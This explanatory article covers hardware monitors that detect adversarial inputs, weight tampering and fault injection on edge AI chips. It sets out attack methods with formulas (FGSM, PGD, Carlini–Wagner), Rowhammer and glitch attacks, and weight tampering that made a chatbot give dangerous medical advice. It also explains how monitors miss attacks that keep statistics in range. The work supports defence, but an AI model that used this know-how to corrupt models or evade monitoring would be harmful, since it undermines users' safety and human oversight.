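# Hardware monitors that detect adversarial inputs and tampering on edge AI chips

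## What does a hardware monitor on an edge AI chip do?

A hardware runtime monitor is a circuit or small companion chip that observes a neural network as it runs and raises an alarm when the run departs from normal. Engineers propose these monitors for edge devices, such as cameras, vehicles, drones and sensors, that run the network where the data is collected instead of in a data centre. Attackers can often interfere with these devices by altering the scene in front of the camera or by disturbing the chip and its memory.

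In 2020 the security company McAfee published a test on two 2016 Teslas, a Model S and a Model X, whose driver-assistance camera used a Mobileye EyeQ3 chip. The researchers stuck about two inches of black electrical tape on a 35 mph sign, lengthening the middle bar of the 3. The camera system classified the sign as 85 mph, the car's display showed 85, and the cruise control began to accelerate the car until the tester braked. This result does not describe cars in general, and McAfee did not reproduce it in a very limited test of a 2020 vehicle with a newer Mobileye camera. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) reports that researchers had generally tested other published attacks on sign recognition only on academic models, which left their effect on commercial systems largely unclear.

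The Tesla case is still a clear example of a silent failure. A well-formed "85" goes straight to the cruise control without the restart or warning light that a crashed program would trigger. In *TERMon*, which describes a monitor they built, Sateesan and Dushku (2026) note more generally that many failures of this kind produce no execution error. The network keeps returning valid and often confident answers after its input or stored numbers can no longer be trusted.

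### One inference, from lens to decision

A neural network does simple arithmetic in layers. Each unit in a layer takes a list of numbers *x*, multiplies them by stored numbers *w*, adds the products and a constant *b*, and passes the sum through a simple function *f*:

*y* = *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*)

Training sets the stored numbers, called weights, which determine what the network computes. The results *y* are called activations and are the input to the next layer. One pass of an input through all the layers is called an inference.

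Nearly all of this work is multiplication and addition, so edge chips often include an AI accelerator, circuitry that does this arithmetic quickly and with little energy. A product page for STMicroelectronics' *STM32N6 series* describes a chip with hardware for every stage: a camera interface, a processor that cleans up the raw image, an accelerator that performs up to 600 billion operations per second, and an Arm Cortex-M55 as the host, the ordinary processor that runs the application.

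Arm (2025) documents its edge accelerator, the Ethos-U85, in enough detail to trace how it processes a picture. The host writes into the accelerator's registers the address of a command stream, a list of operations that a compiler prepared in advance. A memory controller then fetches the commands, the picture and the weights. The weights are usually stored in flash or DRAM outside the accelerator, and the controller may copy those that a layer needs repeatedly into faster on-chip memory. The weights arrive compressed, at eight bits or fewer each, and a decoder unpacks them for the multiply-accumulate array, which performs between 128 and 2,048 multiply-and-add steps per clock cycle, depending on the configuration. An output unit scales the sums down to 8 or 16 bits and applies the function *f*, often ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. The activations go back to memory for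 the next layer. After the last layer, the accelerator leaves the result at an agreed address and sends the host an interrupt, an electrical signal that prompts the processor to respond.

That interrupt usually means only that the job has ended. The *Integrator's Manual* for NVDLA, an open-source accelerator design, likewise describes the accelerator's interrupt as a notice that a task is complete. Neither interrupt indicates whether the answer is right. Arm also assumes that any host software permitted to use the accelerator is trustworthy, and it leaves the system's designer to protect memory against tampering. Without that protection, the accelerator runs a corrupted model the same way it runs an intact one.

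### Observe, compare, respond

A hardware monitor observes a signal from the chip during inference, compares it with a record of normal behaviour, and responds when the two differ.

In Sateesan and Dushku's design, the signal is eight numbers per inference. Two describe the input image (its average and spread), three describe activations inside the network, and three describe how confident the output is. The record is a set of permitted ranges for each possible answer, which Sateesan and Dushku learned from 50,000 inferences by an intact network on ordinary images. If the network answers "cat" and any of the eight numbers falls outside its range for "cat", the circuit flags that inference. When two of the last three inferences are flagged, the circuit raises an alarm through an interrupt to the host and a separate pin to an external safety controller.

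*BARE-AI* (Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) proposes a monitor inside the accelerator that can alert the operator, halt the affected block or attempt a repair. To make a repair, the monitor finds the layers whose activations have drifted furthest from their stored profile. In those layers, it replaces any weight far outside the layer's usual spread with the layer's average weight. The average is a plausible value but seldom the original one, so the method works best on weights that an attacker has pushed to extremes.

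### Where a monitor can tap in

Both of these designs rely mainly on activations, but a monitor can take its signal from other points on the path.

A hardware monitor can check the model's stored weights, among other things. A circuit computes a short signature from the weights and compares it with one taken from the intact model. A mismatch shows that the weights have changed, whether or not the change is harmful. This check can't detect adversarial inputs such as a road sign altered with tape, because they leave the weights unchanged.

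A monitor could also use counts of events inside the chip. Performance counters are hardware registers that count events such as multiplications or cache misses (failed attempts to find data in fast local memory). On an ordinary processor, many of these counts vary with the data because programs branch. In *Secure Machine Learning Hardware*, a review of attacks and defences, Lee, Ashok and colleagues (2024) note that accelerators generally follow a predetermined schedule without conditional branches, and that a dedicated circuit can finish ReLU in a fixed number of cycles whatever the value. A count of operations will therefore often be the same for a clean sign and a taped one. Rahaman and colleagues instead build counters for quantities that do depend on the data, such as the number of zeros among a layer's activations.

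Power draw and electromagnetic emissions also depend on the data, because the current in a digital circuit varies with how much of the circuit is switching. Engineers call such a by-product a side channel. A monitor can measure it from outside, without access to the model. However, an accelerator runs many multipliers at once, and the probe picks up their combined signal. Lee and colleagues describe this mixing as an obstacle for attackers who want to extract secrets, and a defender who uses the same probe faces it too.

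Circuit sensors measure the chip's operating conditions. A dip in the supply voltage slows the logic, and a glitch in the clock shortens the time the logic has to settle. Either can make the circuit store a wrong value. A voltage or timing sensor can detect the disturbance before anyone knows whether it changed an answer. Circuit sensing overlaps with power measurement. For example, Sateesan and Dushku describe UniGuard, a 2024 design by another group, which sends voltage sensor readings to an off-chip classifier that searches the power trace for anomalies.

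Activations are useful to monitor because an altered image, a changed weight or a computing fault can affect the answer only by changing them. They are also easy to summarise. A circuit can keep one small register per statistic and update it as each value arrives, so it never has to store the full set. It can add to a running sum for the average, count zeros, or keep the larger of two numbers for the maximum. Because these summaries discard detail, an attack can change the answer while leaving all the chosen statistics within their usual ranges.

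### Why build it in hardware

All of these comparisons could run as software on the host, and many published detectors do. Sateesan and Dushku give two reasons for using a separate circuit. An intruder who controls the host may be able to switch off a software detector. Software also has to wait when the processor is busy, while a circuit produces its result after a fixed delay. Their prototype, on an FPGA (a chip whose logic engineers can reconfigure after manufacture), takes two clock cycles to reach a decision, about 15 nanoseconds at its top speed.

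Rahaman and colleagues also argue that the monitor's small size makes it harder to attack. A large model's weights fill tens to hundreds of megabytes of DRAM, where an attacker can use Rowhammer, a technique that flips stored bits by repeatedly accessing neighbouring memory rows. Their monitor needs only a few kilobytes, which fit in a type of on-chip memory that Rowhammer does not affect. The argument is sound for Rowhammer but weaker against an attacker who has the device, because lasers and precise electromagnetic pulses can also flip bits inside the accelerator, as Lee and colleagues report. Rahaman and colleagues suggest keeping three copies of the monitor's decision circuit and taking a majority vote, which would add less than 4% to the area of the smallest accelerator they consider.

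Even a well-made monitor circuit leaves several gaps. Rahaman and colleagues concede that an attacker who takes over the trusted firmware can reach the monitor's settings, that a malicious circuit inserted during design or manufacture could bypass the monitor, and that their design does not cover physical probing of the chip. The prototypes also rely partly on software. In Sateesan and Dushku's, a program on the host processor computes the eight numbers and passes them to the circuit, so the 15 nanoseconds cover only the final decision. Compromised software could supply false values, an attack their threat model excludes.

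Hardware also adds no information to the signal. Sateesan and Dushku compared their circuit's results with the same range test run in unrounded arithmetic, and the two agreed on every inference they checked. The circuit missed the attacks that its eight numbers and those ranges did not separate from normal behaviour.

### How to read a detection figure

Two rates describe how well a monitor separates attacks from ordinary use. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless inferences it flags, and the detection rate is the share of attacked inferences it flags. Narrowing the monitor's ranges raises both rates. The designer chooses one setting, and the two rates at that setting are called the operating point. A detection rate means little without its false-positive rate, because a monitor that flags everything detects every attack.

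Sateesan and Dushku set their ranges for a false-positive rate of about 1% and then tested a small image classifier under several conditions.

| Condition | Share of inferences flagged |
|---|---|
| Ordinary images, intact weights (the false-positive rate) | 1.03% |
| Random weight changes that badly reduced accuracy (average) | 88.1% |
| Adversarial images made with PGD | 16.1% |
| Photographs of house numbers, which the network never trained on | 13.6% |
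| Adversarial images made with FGSM | 1.3% |

An adversarial image is one that someone has deliberately altered to make the network answer wrongly. FGSM alters the image in one step and PGD in several smaller ones. In this test, neither changed any pixel by more than 8 of its 255 brightness levels. The two adversarial rows count only images that fooled the network. The monitor flagged FGSM images hardly more often than harmless ones, although at the same setting it caught most inferences by a badly damaged model. The attacker in these tests did not try to evade the monitor.

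Summary scores can hide such weakness. A common one is the area under the ROC curve, the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal input looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It averages over every possible setting, including many that would produce too many false alarms to be usable. One of the eight numbers, which measures how evenly the network spreads its confidence over the possible answers, scored 0.836 at separating images of house numbers from ordinary images, but it detected only 2.8% of the house numbers at a 1% false-positive rate.

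Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is also misleading because it combines missed attacks and false positives into one number. Rahaman and colleagues report detection accuracy of up to 98% on image models, measured in a software emulation on a graphics processor with a larger classifier than the one they designed for the chip. The same figure would be ambiguous even if it were measured on finished silicon. If half of a test set is attacked, accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of harmless inferences left unflagged. A monitor can therefore reach 98% by catching 96% of attacks with no false positives, or by catching every attack while flagging 4% of harmless inferences. The first monitor might be usable in a car, but the second would flag one in every 25 ordinary camera frames.

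Real devices are attacked less than half the time, and when attacks are rare, most of a monitor's flags can be false alarms. If one inference in 10,000 is attacked, a monitor with a 98% detection rate and a 2% false-positive rate would flag 98 of the 100 attacked inferences in a million, along with 19,998 harmless ones. Only about one flag in 205 would be genuine. Accuracy is a poor measure here, because a monitor that never flagged anything would be 99.99% accurate on the same million inferences.

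A monitor has only one chance to detect a single adversarial image, but it has more chances to detect lasting tampering. A changed weight stays in memory and can affect every inference until someone restores it or reloads the model, so the monitor can reduce false alarms by waiting for several flags before it raises one.

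## Which attacks is it meant to catch?

Runtime monitors are mainly meant to catch attacks that make a network on an edge device give wrong answers by changing the input, the stored weights or the computation itself. Islam, Tabassum and colleagues, in *Security Verification of Microelectronic Systems with Integrated AI Accelerators*, also list model stealing, in which attackers query a model until they have enough answers to build a copy, and poisoning, in which someone tampers with the training data. A monitor would struggle to detect either. Each query used to steal a model can be an ordinary input with a correct answer. Poisoning happens before the device ships, so the model is already compromised when engineers record its normal behaviour.

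### Altered inputs

Let *x* be an input, such as an image written as a list of pixel values, and let *C*(*x*) be the network's answer, which is correct. An adversarial perturbation is a list of changes *δ*, one per pixel, such that

*C*(*x* + *δ*) ≠ *C*(*x*) and ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε*

‖*δ*‖ is the size of the change, and *ε* is a limit on it, usually low enough that a person would not notice. Researchers often measure the size as the largest change to any one pixel or as the Euclidean length of *δ*. In a targeted attack, the altered input has to produce one particular wrong answer.

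Small changes to an input work as an attack because their effects add up. For example, a single unit that reads a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels takes in 150,528 numbers. If every weight has a magnitude of 0.001, an attacker can raise the unit's weighted sum by about 4.7 by shifting each number by 8/255 of the brightness range in the direction that increases the sum. If the directions were random, which is closer to how ordinary sensor noise behaves, most of the shifts would cancel and the sum would typically move by about 0.01.

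To find the right directions, an attacker uses a loss function *L*(*x*, *y*), a number that grows as the network's output moves away from the correct answer *y*. Its gradient, ∇*L*, gives the effect of a slight change in each pixel. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) calculates the gradient once and moves every pixel by the full allowance:

*x*′ = *x* + *ε* · sign(∇*L*(*x*, *y*))

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps of size *α* and recalculates the gradient after each one:

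*x*ₜ₊₁ = Π(*x*ₜ + *α* · sign(∇*L*(*x*ₜ, *y*)))

The symbol Π means that any pixel changed by more than *ε* is brought back within that limit. PGD usually fools more networks than FGSM, because the gradient at the original image is only a rough guide to the effect of larger changes. But Sateesan and Dushku's results showed that PGD isn't always harder to detect.

The Carlini–Wagner attack, named after its inventors, looks for the smallest change that works. It minimises

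‖*δ*‖² + *c* · *g*(*x* + *δ*)

where *g* falls as the attacker's chosen answer gains on its nearest rival, and *c* sets how much that counts against the size of the change. The attacker can also demand a wide lead over the rival. The network then gives its wrong answer confidently, which is awkward for a monitor that treats low confidence as a warning sign.

DeepFool also seeks a small change, by heading for the nearest boundary between two answers. If that boundary were flat, with the equation *w*·*x* + *b* = 0, the shortest move to it would be

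*δ* = −(*w*·*x* + *b*) *w* / ‖*w*‖²

DeepFool makes this move as if the boundary were flat. Real boundaries curve, so it recalculates and repeats the move until the model's answer changes. The altered image ends up barely across the boundary, and the model's confidence in its new answer is often low.

In their basic form, all four methods require the model's weights, because the gradient depends on them. An attacker may be able to extract the weights from an edge device. Lee and colleagues describe cold-boot attacks, in which the attacker moves the DRAM to another machine and reads it there, since DRAM holds its data briefly after the power goes off. Someone who buys one camera could therefore use its model to craft adversarial inputs that work against every camera running the same model. Attackers without the weights can estimate gradients from many queries, or train a substitute network,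 since images that fool one network often fool another.

The attacker also needs a way to deliver the changes. Setting exact pixel values requires access to the image after the camera has captured it. A physical patch, such as a sticker or printed pattern, doesn't require that access. The attacker changes only the patch area, but by any amount, and designs the pattern to work on average across many distances, angles and lighting conditions. The tape in McAfee's Tesla test was a much simpler alteration of this kind. Islam and colleagues also list direct manipulation of what cameras, microphones and other sensors pick up.

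Some crafted inputs waste energy or time and may leave the answer correct, so a monitor that checks only for wrong answers can miss them. Many accelerators save power by skipping multiplications by zero, so an image that produces few zero activations takes more energy to process. In object detection, an image that triggers thousands of candidate objects can keep the host processor busy sorting them. Lee and colleagues classify battery drain and slowdowns as attacks on availability, and note that a late answer can cause harm in a self-driving car.

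### Altered weights

The effect of changing a stored weight depends heavily on which bit changes. Many edge chips store weights as signed 8-bit integers, in which the top bit counts for −128 and the others for 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. For example, +5 is stored as 00000101, or 4 + 1.

| Stored bits | Change | Value | Product with an activation of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00000101 | none | +5 | +100 |
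| 00000100 | lowest bit flipped | +4 | +80 |
| 10000101 | top bit flipped | −123 | −2,460 |

When a layer adds hundreds of products, changing one of them from 100 to 80 usually has little effect on the sum, but a change to −2,460 can outweigh all the others combined.

One bit flip can change a floating-point weight much more than an 8-bit weight. Floating-point weights are common on GPUs (graphics processors, the chips that run most AI models in data centres). A 16-bit floating-point number has five exponent bits, which set its scale. Flipping the top one from 0 to 1 multiplies a small weight by 65,536, so 0.01 becomes about 655. A single flip moves an 8-bit weight by at most 128 steps on a scale of 256, so an attacker who wants to wreck an 8-bit network usually needs several well-placed flips.

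An attacker may have aims other than wrecking the network. Islam and colleagues describe stealthy attacks that leave the model working but make it misclassify particular inputs. Bit flips can also install a backdoor, which makes the network misbehave only when the input contains a trigger the attacker chose. Both attacks are harder to notice than a collapse in accuracy, but a chip can detect altered weights by checking the stored numbers directly, as a later section explains.

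Rowhammer attacks flip bits in DRAM, which stores each bit as a small electric charge. The charge leaks away, so the memory refreshes every row at intervals of tens of milliseconds to restore it. Opening one row repeatedly makes the charge in nearby rows leak faster, and enough accesses between two refreshes will flip a neighbouring bit. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) reports that in earlier tests the number of accesses needed fell from 139,000 in DDR3 memory to about 10,000 in DDR4 and 4,800 in LPDDR4, a low-power type used in phones and many edge devices.

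A Rowhammer attacker has to run a program on the device, but needs neither physical contact nor permission to write to the model's memory. Only certain memory cells flip, so the attacker has to find them and get the weights stored there. Modern memory chips also track heavily used rows and refresh their neighbours early, although researchers have repeatedly found access patterns that get past this defence. The attack doesn't work on a small device that keeps its weights only in flash and on-chip memory, because the device has no DRAM.

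Other ways of changing the weights give an attacker more control than Rowhammer does. Someone with physical access can flip DRAM bits with lasers or electromagnetic pulses, or tap the wires between the memory and the accelerator and change the data as it passes, as Lee and colleagues report. An intruder who gains full control of the host software may be able to write any weights they like.

### Faults in the computation

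The input and the weights can both be intact while the accelerator still produces a wrong result. The voltage dips and clock glitches described earlier cause this by breaking a timing condition that has to hold in every clock cycle:

*t*(*V*) + *s* ≤ *T*

Here *t*(*V*) is the time the signals take to settle at supply voltage *V*, *s* is a small safety margin and *T* is the length of the clock cycle. A voltage dip increases *t*, and a clock glitch shortens *T*. Carries pass from the low bits to the high ones, so the high bits often settle last. The resulting error can be large, like a flip in the top bit of a weight.

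Voltage and clock glitches affect every part of the chip that shares the disturbed supply or clock. Electromagnetic pulses are more local, because they induce currents in the wiring close to the probe. A focused laser can disturb an even smaller area by generating current in the transistors it strikes, but the attacker usually has to open the chip's package first.

These attacks usually require someone to hold the device or get close to it. Shared FPGAs in the cloud are an exception, because one customer's circuit can disturb the power supply of another's. Most cameras and vehicles don't run strangers' circuits on their chips, so the more relevant concern there is physical access, which may be extensive for an owner, a thief or a repair technician.

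Many computing faults do no harm. The error in a single product may be too small to affect the answer, and because ReLU outputs zero for any negative sum, an error has no effect if the sum was negative and stays negative. An attacker therefore has to disturb the right operation at the right moment, or cause enough errors that some of them matter.

A hardware Trojan is a malicious circuit added to a chip during design or manufacture. It typically has a trigger, which responds to a rare condition, and a payload, which does the damage. According to Lee and colleagues, Trojans can leak data, flip bits, produce faulty outputs or drain the battery. The attacker needs access to the supply chain, for example at the factory or at a company that sells ready-made circuit blocks, but may never have to touch the finished device. Because the trigger condition is rare, the chip can pass normal factory tests.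 If engineers record a baseline of normal behaviour on chips that contain a dormant Trojan, the baseline will include the Trojan's small effect on power draw.

### How long the attack lasts

A transient attack affects one inference, or a few, and then disappears. A persistent attack continues to affect inferences until someone removes the cause. If a monitor flags each attacked inference with probability *p*, and the outcomes are independent, the chance of at least one flag in *n* attacked inferences is

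1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

When each attacked image has a 16% chance (*p*) of causing a flag, ten in a row have an 83% chance of causing at least one. False positives accumulate the same way. A false-positive rate of 1% gives almost a 10% chance of at least one false flag in ten harmless inferences.

Sateesan and Dushku's rule of two flags in three inferences suppresses most of these false alarms. Again assuming independence, a weight change that causes flags 88% of the time would raise an alarm in about 96% of three-inference windows. Harmless inferences, with a false-positive rate of about 1%, would raise one in about 0.03% of windows. A single attacked image can contribute only one flag, so it cannot raise the alarm unless the monitor also flags a harmless inference just before or after it.

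Treating each inference as an independent chance to detect an attack is optimistic. Successive camera frames look alike, and a changed weight affects similar frames in similar ways, so a monitor that misses the first attacked inference is more likely to miss the next. If an attacker has chosen the change to keep every monitored signal in its normal range, checking more inferences won't help. A later section covers these adaptive attacks.

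What the attacker changes also doesn't fully determine how long an attack lasts. A patch on a road sign is an input attack, but a camera running at 30 frames per second may capture it in 60 frames over two seconds. A Trojan is permanent, yet its payload may act on a single inference. A bit flipped in DRAM persists until the device reloads its weights from flash, but a change written to the flash itself can survive a restart.

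| Attack | Access needed | Duration | Visible traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial perturbation | The digital input, and usually the model or a substitute | One inference for each altered input | Unusual activations in some cases; weights intact |
| Physical patch | The scene in front of the sensor | As long as the patch is in view | Unusual activations over several frames; the patch itself |
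| Energy-wasting input | The input | One inference for each altered input | More power, fewer zeros or a longer run; the answer may be correct |
| Rowhammer | A program running on the device | Until the weights are reloaded | Changed weights; heavy memory traffic; memory-error reports |
| Weight changes by privileged software | Control of the host software or firmware | Until the weights are reloaded, or longer if the stored file changes too | Changed weights in memory, possibly with an intact file in storage |
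| Voltage or clock glitch | The power or clock supply, usually by physical contact | Usually a few clock cycles | A voltage or timing disturbance; wrong intermediate results |
| Electromagnetic pulse or laser | Close physical access; usually an opened package for a laser | Brief, or until the chip overwrites a flipped bit | A local disturbance; wrong results or changed stored bits |
| Hardware Trojan | The design or manufacturing process | Permanent circuit, often with brief effects | Few before the trigger; then faulty outputs or extra power |

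### Attacks on real hardware in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have recently demonstrated several attacks on GPUs in workstations and data centres. In 2025 Lin, Qu and Saileshwar carried out the first Rowhammer attack on a discrete GPU, which has its own memory. They used NVIDIA's RTX A6000, a workstation model that customers can also rent in the cloud. They tested each of four memory banks for about 30 hours and found eight bits that flipped in total.

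They then let an attacker's program and a victim's image classifier take turns on the same GPU, and steered the victim's 16-bit weights onto the weak cells. Two of the flips hit a weight's top exponent bit and reduced the accuracy of ResNet50, a standard image classifier, from 80.26% to 0.08% and 0.02% respectively. Two others hit bits that hold a weight's finer digits, and reduced accuracy by at most 0.08 percentage points across five networks. These figures are the worst results from 50 attempts, each on a different weight. Still, one of the damaging flips destroyed nearly all of a network's accuracy after eight attempts on average.

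Lin and colleagues ran the attack with the GPU's error-correcting memory (ECC) switched off, and ECC would have repaired these single-bit flips. With the same method, they found no flips on a laptop RTX 3080 or on an A100, a data-centre GPU with a different type of memory.

*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested a stronger attack on four NVIDIA workstation GPUs, three of them rented in the cloud. With ECC off, the attack produced roughly 72,000 to 377,000 flips per gigabyte, compared with 16 in the 2025 work. At that rate, some 16-byte blocks get too many flips for ECC, which can correct one wrong bit per block and detect two. With ECC on, the A6000 had about one uncorrectable error per hour, and each one made the GPU unusable until it was reset.

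The researchers also gained administrator privileges with ECC on, partly because the GPU responded slowly. After it detected an uncorrectable error, it took about 10 milliseconds to stop the running programs, and the attacker's program could use the corrupted data in that time. The same problem could affect any runtime monitor if the device is slow to act on its alarm.

A different kind of attack, which does not depend on Rowhammer, concerns the machines that run chatbots. A component with enough privileges can change a model's weights in memory after the usual checks on the model have finished, according to *Trusted AI Requires Trusted Infrastructure*, a report by the security company Eclypsium quoted in International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026). Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes the work as a joint demonstration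 with NVIDIA. Lyngaas (2026) covered the research for CNN in October 2026, in *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*.

Many components may have such privileges. *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) lists software, firmware, memory controllers, management processors and input/output devices, and identifies the host machine as the easiest target. The Taiwanese news article *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026) describes two results: altered weights raised the probability that a model gave to a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, and a model advised a patient with chest pain to stay home instead of seeking immediate care. Eclypsium said that such an attack takes less than a minute and that users would not notice it. NVIDIA replied that the industry already knew of such scenarios and that strong memory-access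 protections block this route.

The demonstration is better evidence of what an intruder can do with privileged access than of how easy that access is to get. The weakness also matters for edge devices, because many of their accelerators read weights from memory that the host controls. Checking a model only when it loads would miss later changes on either kind of machine.

The Rowhammer results are harder to apply to edge devices. The GPU attacks used GDDR6 graphics memory, and the attack on model accuracy used 16-bit floating-point weights. Many edge chips use LPDDR memory and 8-bit integers instead. The attacker also has to run a program on the same hardware, which is common in a shared cloud but unusual on a camera that runs only its manufacturer's software. Phones are more exposed because they run apps from many sources. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar cite two older attacks, Drammer and Grand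 Pwning Unit, that flipped bits in the memory of mobile devices. Drammer used the flips to gain higher privileges, which could give an attacker access to a model's weights.

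## Can event counters reveal an adversarial input?

Event counters can reveal an adversarial input only if the input changes how much work the chip does, and published experiments give conflicting results on how often that happens. If an attacker alters a picture of a cat so that the network classifies it as a dog, the altered picture usually activates different units than an ordinary picture of a dog would. In *Detect Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks With GPU Monitoring* (2021), Zoppi and Ceccarelli hypothesised that this difference also changes the load on the processor, and that a monitor can detect the change.

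If the hypothesis holds, a monitor can work without access to the network's weights or activations. A camera maker that buys a network as a sealed program could still count cache misses while the program runs.

### When a count depends on the image

Different activations don't always produce different counts. Consider a layer that passes *n* activations to *m* units, where *z* of the activations are zero. A dense accelerator, which multiplies every activation by every weight, performs *n* × *m* multiplications for any image. An accelerator that skips zeros performs

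(*n* − *z*) × *m*

With 1,000 activations and 500 units, the dense design always performs 500,000 multiplications. The zero-skipping design performs 200,000 if an ordinary image produces 600 zeros, and 215,000, or 7.5% more, if an adversarial image produces 570.

A counter of nonzero activations records how many there were but not which ones. Two images that activate completely different sets of 400 units give the same count. A total for the whole network can also hide changes, because extra zeros in one layer may offset missing zeros in another. Separate counts for each layer avoid that problem but need more registers.

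Whether branch and cache-miss counts vary with the image depends on how the software is written. A program can compute ReLU with a branch ("if the sum is negative, output zero"), and the number of branches the processor mispredicts will then depend on the image. Optimised libraries usually take the larger of the sum and zero in a single instruction, which involves no branch. Dense code reads every weight in the same order for every image, so the number of cache misses should stay the same unless other programs interfere. Code that skips zeros can also skip the matching weights, which makes its memory traffic depend on the image.

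A positive result on one combination of chip, network and software library may therefore not carry over to another. It is especially unlikely to carry over from a general-purpose processor to a dense accelerator with a fixed schedule.

### Processor counts for each answer

*AdvHunter* (Alam and Maniatakos, 2024) applies the idea to ordinary processor counters. It assumes the defender can see the network's final answer but not its confidence or internal values.

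The method first runs ordinary images through the network and groups the counts by answer. For each answer *c*, it then fits a Gaussian mixture model, which describes the counts as a blend of several bell curves:

*p*(*v* | *c*) = Σₖ *π*ₖ · N(*v*; *μ*ₖ, *σ*ₖ²)

Here *v* is the count, such as the number of cache misses, and *π*ₖ is the share of images under bell curve *k*, which has mean *μ*ₖ and standard deviation *σ*ₖ. A blend fits better than a single curve when images with the same answer fall into distinct groups, such as close-ups and distant views. For each new image, the monitor looks up the model for the network's answer and computes −log *p*(*v* | *c*), which is large when the count is unusual for that answer. It flags the image if this score exceeds a threshold.

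Comparing a count only with counts for the same answer matters because a count can be normal for one answer and abnormal for another. Suppose that images classified as "cat" typically cause 2.00 million cache misses and images classified as "dog" cause 2.06 million, each with a standard deviation of 10,000. An altered cat picture that causes 2.01 million misses but is classified as "dog" is five standard deviations below the usual count for dogs, but a single range covering both animals would miss it.

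*Multi-Layer Adversarial Detection for Ship Segmentation on NVIDIA Jetson Orin* (Bouhlal and Brust) reports that AdvHunter detected adversarial inputs with up to 99.25% accuracy by monitoring cache misses. It also summarises an earlier negative result from *Can Hardware Performance Counters Detect Adversarial Inputs?* (Derasari, Koppineedi and Venkataramani, 2020), which tested FGSM images with a small perturbation limit of 0.01. Some processor counters changed by about 1%, but not consistently enough to separate adversarial images from ordinary ones.

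Both results could be correct, since the experiments used different networks, software and attacks. But 99.25% is a best-case accuracy, which does not give the detection rate at a tolerable false-positive rate.

### Coarser readings from GPUs

Zoppi and Ceccarelli tested their hypothesis on a workstation GPU with NVIDIA's standard monitoring utility, which reports readings such as power draw and clock speed. These are much coarser than a count of cache misses. The test covered 12 networks, three image sets and 14 attacks, along with all-black and all-white images. They trained a classifier to distinguish readings taken during ordinary images from those taken during attacks.

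With all the attacks mixed together, the classifier's accuracy reached 81% on one network that classifies handwritten digits. On two networks that classify small colour photographs, it was 67% and 65%, where guessing would give 50%. The classifier did better when it only had to recognise one known attack, and exceeded 90% for several attacks on the digit networks. Power draw, which the next section examines, was the most informative reading.

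The set-up favoured the monitor. The utility gave about 33 readings per second, and each reading could cover many small images, so the researchers ran images of one kind for about 15 seconds at a time. Zoppi and Ceccarelli acknowledge that their monitor could not catch a few adversarial images scattered among ordinary ones. They also shuffled the readings before dividing them into training and test sets. Readings taken 30 milliseconds apart could then fall in different sets, which may have inflated the accuracy.

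The monitor detected failed attacks about as well as successful ones, so it was apparently responding to changes in the image rather than to a wrong answer. This would help a defender who wants to know about every attempt, but harmless changes, such as noise from an ageing sensor, might also trigger the monitor.

### The German aerospace study

Bouhlal and Brust, of the German Aerospace Center, presented a similar test at Germany's 2025 aerospace congress. They ran it on an NVIDIA Jetson AGX Orin, an edge computer board for machines such as drones and robots. The network marked the pixels that showed ships in satellite images.

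They altered the images in ten ways. Two were the FGSM and PGD attacks. The other eight were a milder and a stronger version of each of four general distortions: random noise, blur, inverted colours, and salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels white or black. Each method produced 10,000 altered images to compare with 10,000 originals.

For every inference, the researchers collected three sets of measurements:

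- **Hardware readings:** memory use, processor load, temperature and power, taken every 10 milliseconds with NVIDIA's Tegrastats utility.
- **Profiling:** statistics of the network's output, such as its average and maximum ship probability, plus the time each operation took.
- **Image features:** properties of the picture itself, including brightness, texture and fine detail.

A long experiment warms the board, so a classifier could mistake a hot chip for an attack if all the altered images came last. Bouhlal and Brust avoided this by processing one original image, then one image with each type of alteration, and repeating the cycle. They also cleared memory after each inference. They trained a separate classifier for each alteration and each set of measurements, using 14,000 images for training and 6,000 for testing.

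Their counts of right and wrong verdicts give the following rates. Each cell shows the detection rate, then the false-positive rate.

| Alteration | Hardware readings | Profiling | Image features |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 47.7% / 48.6% | 57.8% / 24.1% | 99.8% / 0.5% |
| PGD | 47.4% / 48.2% | 93.9% / 25.0% | 100% / 0.2% |
| Stronger salt-and-pepper noise | 47.8% / 47.9% | 74.8% / 8.8% | 100% / 0% |
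| Milder blur | 49.8% / 48.3% | 53.5% / 50.7% | 99.9% / 0.1% |

The hardware readings did no better than chance on any of the ten alterations, with an area under the ROC curve between 0.484 and 0.507.

Bouhlal and Brust suggest two reasons for this failure. Tegrastats measures the whole board, including background Linux tasks, and small changes to an image may alter the workload too little to stand out from that noise. There may also have been almost no difference to detect, because the network ran in standard PyTorch, a common machine-learning library that normally performs the same dense arithmetic for every image.

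Profiling detected 94% of PGD images, but it also flagged a quarter of the ordinary ones. The classifier relied mostly on measurements of the network's output, and less on operation times, which reflect the hardware's behaviour.

The image features separated altered images from originals almost perfectly, and a program can compute them before inference without any counters. This result also needs caution, because each classifier was tested on the same alteration it was trained on, and no attacker tried to evade detection. The features included file size, which can reflect how an image was saved, but frequency, texture and colour measurements were the most informative.

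The study is strong evidence against using general board readings to detect adversarial images. It doesn't refute AdvHunter, because Tegrastats doesn't count cache misses or branches. As a next step, Bouhlal and Brust propose finer tools that isolate the inference from other activity.

### SAMURAI: counters inside the accelerator

*Runtime Detection of Adversarial Attacks in AI Accelerators Using Performance Counters* (Rahaman, Chatterjee and Bhunia, March 2025) proposed SAMURAI, a design that puts purpose-built counters inside the accelerator.

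For each inference, SAMURAI's AI performance counters record the number and share of zeros in a layer and the average, minimum and maximum activation in dense layers. They also record the number of multiply-and-add operations, the throughput and the entropy, which describes how evenly values are spread. A trained classifier called TANTO uses these measurements to classify the inference as normal or attacked. In tests with three networks and three image sets, SAMURAI's detection accuracy reached 98%.

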